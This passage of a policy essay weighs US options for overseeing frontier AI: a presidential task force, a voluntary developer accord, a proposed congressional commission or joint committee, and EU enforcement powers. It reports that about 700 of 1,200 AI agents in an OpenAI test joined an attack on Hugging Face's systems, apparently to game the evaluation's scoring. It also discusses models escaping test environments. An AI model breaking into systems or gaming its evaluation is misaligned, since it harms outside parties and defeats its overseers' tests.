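The government has few people of its own who could check what companies say. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department centre that tests new models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to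 a White House office. This could give the centre more influence, or make it easier for the White House to soften its findings.

Democratic Representative Lori Trahan thought the task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce protections or publicity. The task force came five days after Trump met AI executives and a month before the midterm elections, which fits Kitts's view of presidential panels as damage control. But the Robb-Silberman Commission also began as a way to relieve pressure, and its proposals went further than the White House had planned. Its members had reputations independent of the president, while Trump can dismiss or reassign the officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force.

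### An accord with dates but no penalties

Clayton also has to carry out an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed at the White House on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the one-page document's formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including their own evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. Trump called these standards "morally binding". The accord carries no penalties and at first had no timetable.

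The companies agreed to deadlines when they met the task force on 3 December, according to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum standards for those controls, and it would "aim to" have a committee of independent directors review its compliance.

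That is quick by the standards of most commissions, and anyone can check in January whether each company has named an auditor. The auditors' findings will be harder to learn, because none of the steps in the White House's account gives officials or the public a right to see them. A company that chooses its own auditor can also choose a lenient one.

Supporters of self-regulation view the accord more favorably. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions open. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can be effective if the government and other interested groups take part. Voluntary promises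 can also become the basis for a law, as the companies' 2024 promises in Seoul did for California's SB 53. But California's legislature had to make those promises legally binding, which the Super Intelligence Force can't do.

### Investigators whom OpenAI let in

In August, METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their findings on the Hugging Face attack. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the evaluation would score them. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another were in OpenAI's records.

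Neither organisation had a legal right to those records. OpenAI chose to grant access, so readers have to trust that it did not withhold anything important. The investigators also could not order OpenAI to change its tests. They could publish their findings, which may have been enough to influence a company whose customers were paying attention. Microsoft had changed how it paid its executives after a similar report from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which also had no power to compel.

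OpenAI had a good reason to let the investigators in, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A company whose model escapes without anyone outside noticing has no such reason. Voluntary investigations are therefore likely to cover the incidents that outsiders know about, and we can learn little from them about how many others there were.

The FTC's investigation of METR may turn out to be justified, but it could make small organisations more reluctant to examine dangerous tests for fear of a federal inquiry.

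### A commission or a committee of Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Legislators are under more pressure than they were when Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, although no AI disaster has killed thousands of people, as the September 2001 attacks did.

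Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Zoë Baird advised President Biden's commerce secretary on technology. Her commission would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of public interest groups and companies, AI developers among them. It would answer four questions:

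- What should the federal government do about AI, and which abilities does it lack?
- What should developers and users of AI be responsible for, and how should the government enforce this?
- How should developers, agencies and allies share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Six months is very little time for all this work. The 9/11 Commission took 20 months from its founding statute to its report, and Robb-Silberman took about 13. California's working group on AI published a draft in about six months, but it had three leaders, no subpoenas and no foreign policy to consider. Tama's findings support narrow mandates, so Baird's commission would probably do better if Congress limited it to her second and third questions.

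Baird cites the Aspin-Brown and 9/11 commissions as precedents. Aspin-Brown changed little. The 9/11 Commission is a more encouraging precedent, but it had subpoena power and the support of the victims' families. Baird doesn't propose subpoena power, a rule on publication or a duty to respond, so Congress would have to add them to the statute.

The Center for American Progress, the think tank where Baird is a senior fellow, proposes a different plan. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* starts from the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors. The center considers this threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively, through a temporary committee of members from both houses.

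A joint committee has a legal advantage over Baird's commission because the two houses can create one by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. Creating a commission by statute takes Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. A minority of senators could still filibuster the concurrent resolution, so the Democrats would need at least four Republican votes.

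Other members have proposed something similar. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November, Senator John Hickenlooper urged both candidates for Democratic leader to create a select committee. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Chris Van Hollen supported the idea, while Ron Wyden wanted to see the details first. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

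Cruz's objection resembles the resistance in 2004, when members of Congress refused to give up their committees' powers over intelligence. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders, seeking to protect their jurisdictions, were lobbying against a select panel. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker in January, declined to rule out such a panel. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen as their leader, and Schumer had not said where he stood.

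Congress can investigate AI companies through its existing committees, which have subpoena power. The Democrats will control that power from 3 January 2027, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects members' promises to use it. A congressional subpoena is stronger against a company than against the executive. If a company refuses to comply, a 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal court to order compliance, but that law doesn't cover executive officials acting in their official roles.

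Two smaller efforts deal with AI, but neither could fill the gap. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Economy of the Future Commission Act, a bill from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner. Its commission would look for ways to support workers as AI changes the job market, but would not address model safety. In the House, members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November that plans to assess incidents quickly and brief Congress. It will rely on its members' contacts in industry and government because a caucus has no subpoena power.

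The table compares the two reviews that exist with the two main proposals.

| | Super Intelligence Force | METR and Redwood | Baird's commission (proposed) | Joint select committee (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The president | Nobody; OpenAI gave them access | Not specified; probably congressional leaders and perhaps the president | Leaders of both houses |
| Legal basis | The president's announcement and a charter | OpenAI's consent | A statute | A concurrent resolution |
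| Compelled access | None, though the FTC has its own powers | None | Only if the statute grants subpoena power | Subpoenas, if the resolution grants them |
| Publication | At the White House's discretion | Both published in August 2026 | Depends on the statute | The committee decides, within secrecy rules |
| Duty to respond | None for its own advice | None | Only if Congress adds one | None, but members can draft bills and vote on them |
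| Legal effect | Advice | Advice | Advice | None until Congress passes a law |
| Protection from abolition | None | Outside the government's control, but dependent on access | Lasts until its closing date unless Congress repeals the statute | Normally ends with that Congress, in January 2029 |

The committee seems to have the most power to compel access and the closest ties to legislation, but it could be as divided as Congress, as the joint deficit committee was in 2011. A committee with a Democratic majority could at least issue a report, though Republicans might dismiss it.

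### Rules that already bind the same companies

Illinois will require annual independent audits of frontier developers' compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California's legislators had removed such a requirement from SB 53. The White House accord should produce auditors a year earlier, but each signatory can stop paying its auditor at any time. The Illinois law will bind developers whether or not they signed the accord. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors must check and who sees their reports. Congress could override the Illinois law before the first audit.

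The European Commission, the EU's permanent executive, already has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through the model's interface or to its source code. It can also make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

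The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A developer can challenge a fine in court, but it can't ignore the Commission's requests the way it could ignore those from the Super Intelligence Force.

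The AI Act limits these powers by exempting research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, and lawyers could argue over whether the exemption covers a test that reaches another company's servers. The European Commission might also hesitate to fine an American company while Washington objects to European regulation.

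A temporary commission had little to do with this. The European Commission appointed an expert group in 2018, and its advice influenced the rules for high-risk uses of AI. But member governments and the European Parliament added the rules on general-purpose models later, in negotiations that sped up after the release of ChatGPT. Legislators who want to regulate companies and have the votes can do so without waiting for a panel.

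### One recommendation by two routes

The Super Intelligence Force may well recommend a reporting rule, such as one requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government within 72 hours if a model escapes a test environment or enters a system without permission. Its reported charter proposes examining whether companies should have a legal duty to report breaches and hacks.

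In that case the recommendation reaches Trump and Wiles by February 2027. Nothing obliges them to publish it, so if they reject it, the public may never know. If they like it, the easiest step is to ask the signatories to add 72-hour reporting to the accord, with Michael's system receiving the reports. This could happen within weeks, and officials would then learn of some incidents in time to limit the damage.

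A company's public promise to report incidents would not be a binding reform. The FTC might sue a company for deceiving customers if it made that promise and then hid an incident. But the FTC would first have to learn of the incident, and companies could reduce the risk of a lawsuit by promising less.

Trump could go further with an executive order, for example by requiring federal contractors to report. The order would bind only companies that want government business, and he or a later president could change it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. A lasting requirement for every developer would need an act of Congress.

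Suppose Congress creates a commission with subpoena power in February 2027 and its members start work in April. They obtain companies' internal incident logs and compare them with the reports Michael's system received. If they find 40 serious incidents and only 15 reports, they have evidence, which the task force could not have collected, that voluntary reporting doesn't work. They recommend the 72-hour rule in October and attach a draft bill that defines an incident, names the office that receives reports and sets a fine.

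Under a duty to respond like the one for transport safety, the commerce secretary would then have 90 days to accept the recommendation or publish detailed reasons for refusing it. The secretary could reply that companies already report voluntarily, but the commission's count would make that hard to defend. If the recommendation came out in October 2027, the response would be due in January 2028, but Congress usually finishes the year's defence bill in December. To get a response before then, the commission would have to publish its proposal on reporting by the summer, as the earlier AI commission did with its quarterly papers, or Congress would have to set a shorter deadline for responding.

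The duty to respond doesn't secure any votes for a bill. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and that overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for the bill, overriding Trump would still take 11 Republican senators and about 31 more representatives. Wiblin sees some signs that mandatory reporting could win majorities of this size. The commission's count of hidden incidents would help, and so would attaching the rule to a defence bill that Trump wants to sign. Default adoption would not remove the need for these votes, since the new duty requires a statute in any case.

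If the rule passes, the Commerce Department's testing centre is the obvious choice to read the reports, but in its present state it would struggle to investigate an escaped model. Without inspectors who can look at a company's logs, it would also rarely discover incidents the company failed to report.

The same companies already have to report critical incidents to California under SB 53, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. A federal law would mainly give the reports to officials who can respond nationwide, but it could make things worse if it overrode stricter state rules. Lau and colleagues describe a new version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI safety, that would override only state laws weaker than its own.

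### Speed, delay and expertise

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act on AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* also quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who says action "can't wait until 2027". If Hinton is right, a commission that starts in April and reports in October would use up a good part of that time.

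Baird proposes taking some steps at once, such as requiring embedded independent reviewers, and leaving the design of permanent rules to the commission. This makes some sense, because the question of who may inspect a company changes more slowly than the models do. But most of the delay in the worked example comes from finding the votes, and emergency measures need votes too. A commission is a poor response to a danger that may arrive within months, and is better suited to deciding what kind of inspectorate the country should have for the next decade.

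A commission can also give legislators an excuse to wait, even though several bills already exist. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. Hickenlooper complained that Congress had made too little progress since Democrats formed an AI working group three years earlier.

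Legislators can act while a commission is sitting, though, as Congress did with the Dodd-Frank Act and Canada's Parliament did with its main law on foreign interference. In both cases, those in power wanted a law quickly. Opponents of AI regulation would have a strong incentive to argue that Congress should wait for the experts, and Trump could use the same argument to justify a veto. A commission could therefore delay the bills closest to passing. That risk matters less for a pause on AI development, which has almost no chance of becoming law while Trump is president.

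The last worry is that any review of AI needs the industry's help to understand the technology. AI companies employ many of the people who know the newest models best, and Baird would put developers on her commission. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had industry members and did not address safety duties. That is a reason for caution, though its mandate explains the omission at least as well as its membership does.

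A commission can hear from engineers as witnesses without giving their employers a vote on its recommendations. California found independent reviewers for its report, and Britain funds a much larger testing institute than the United States does. METR and Redwood had enough expertise to analyse the Hugging Face attack once they had OpenAI's records. Outside experts may be fewer and less up to date than the companies' own staff, but a shortage of experts is easier to fix than a lack of access, since a government can hire people without the companies' consent.
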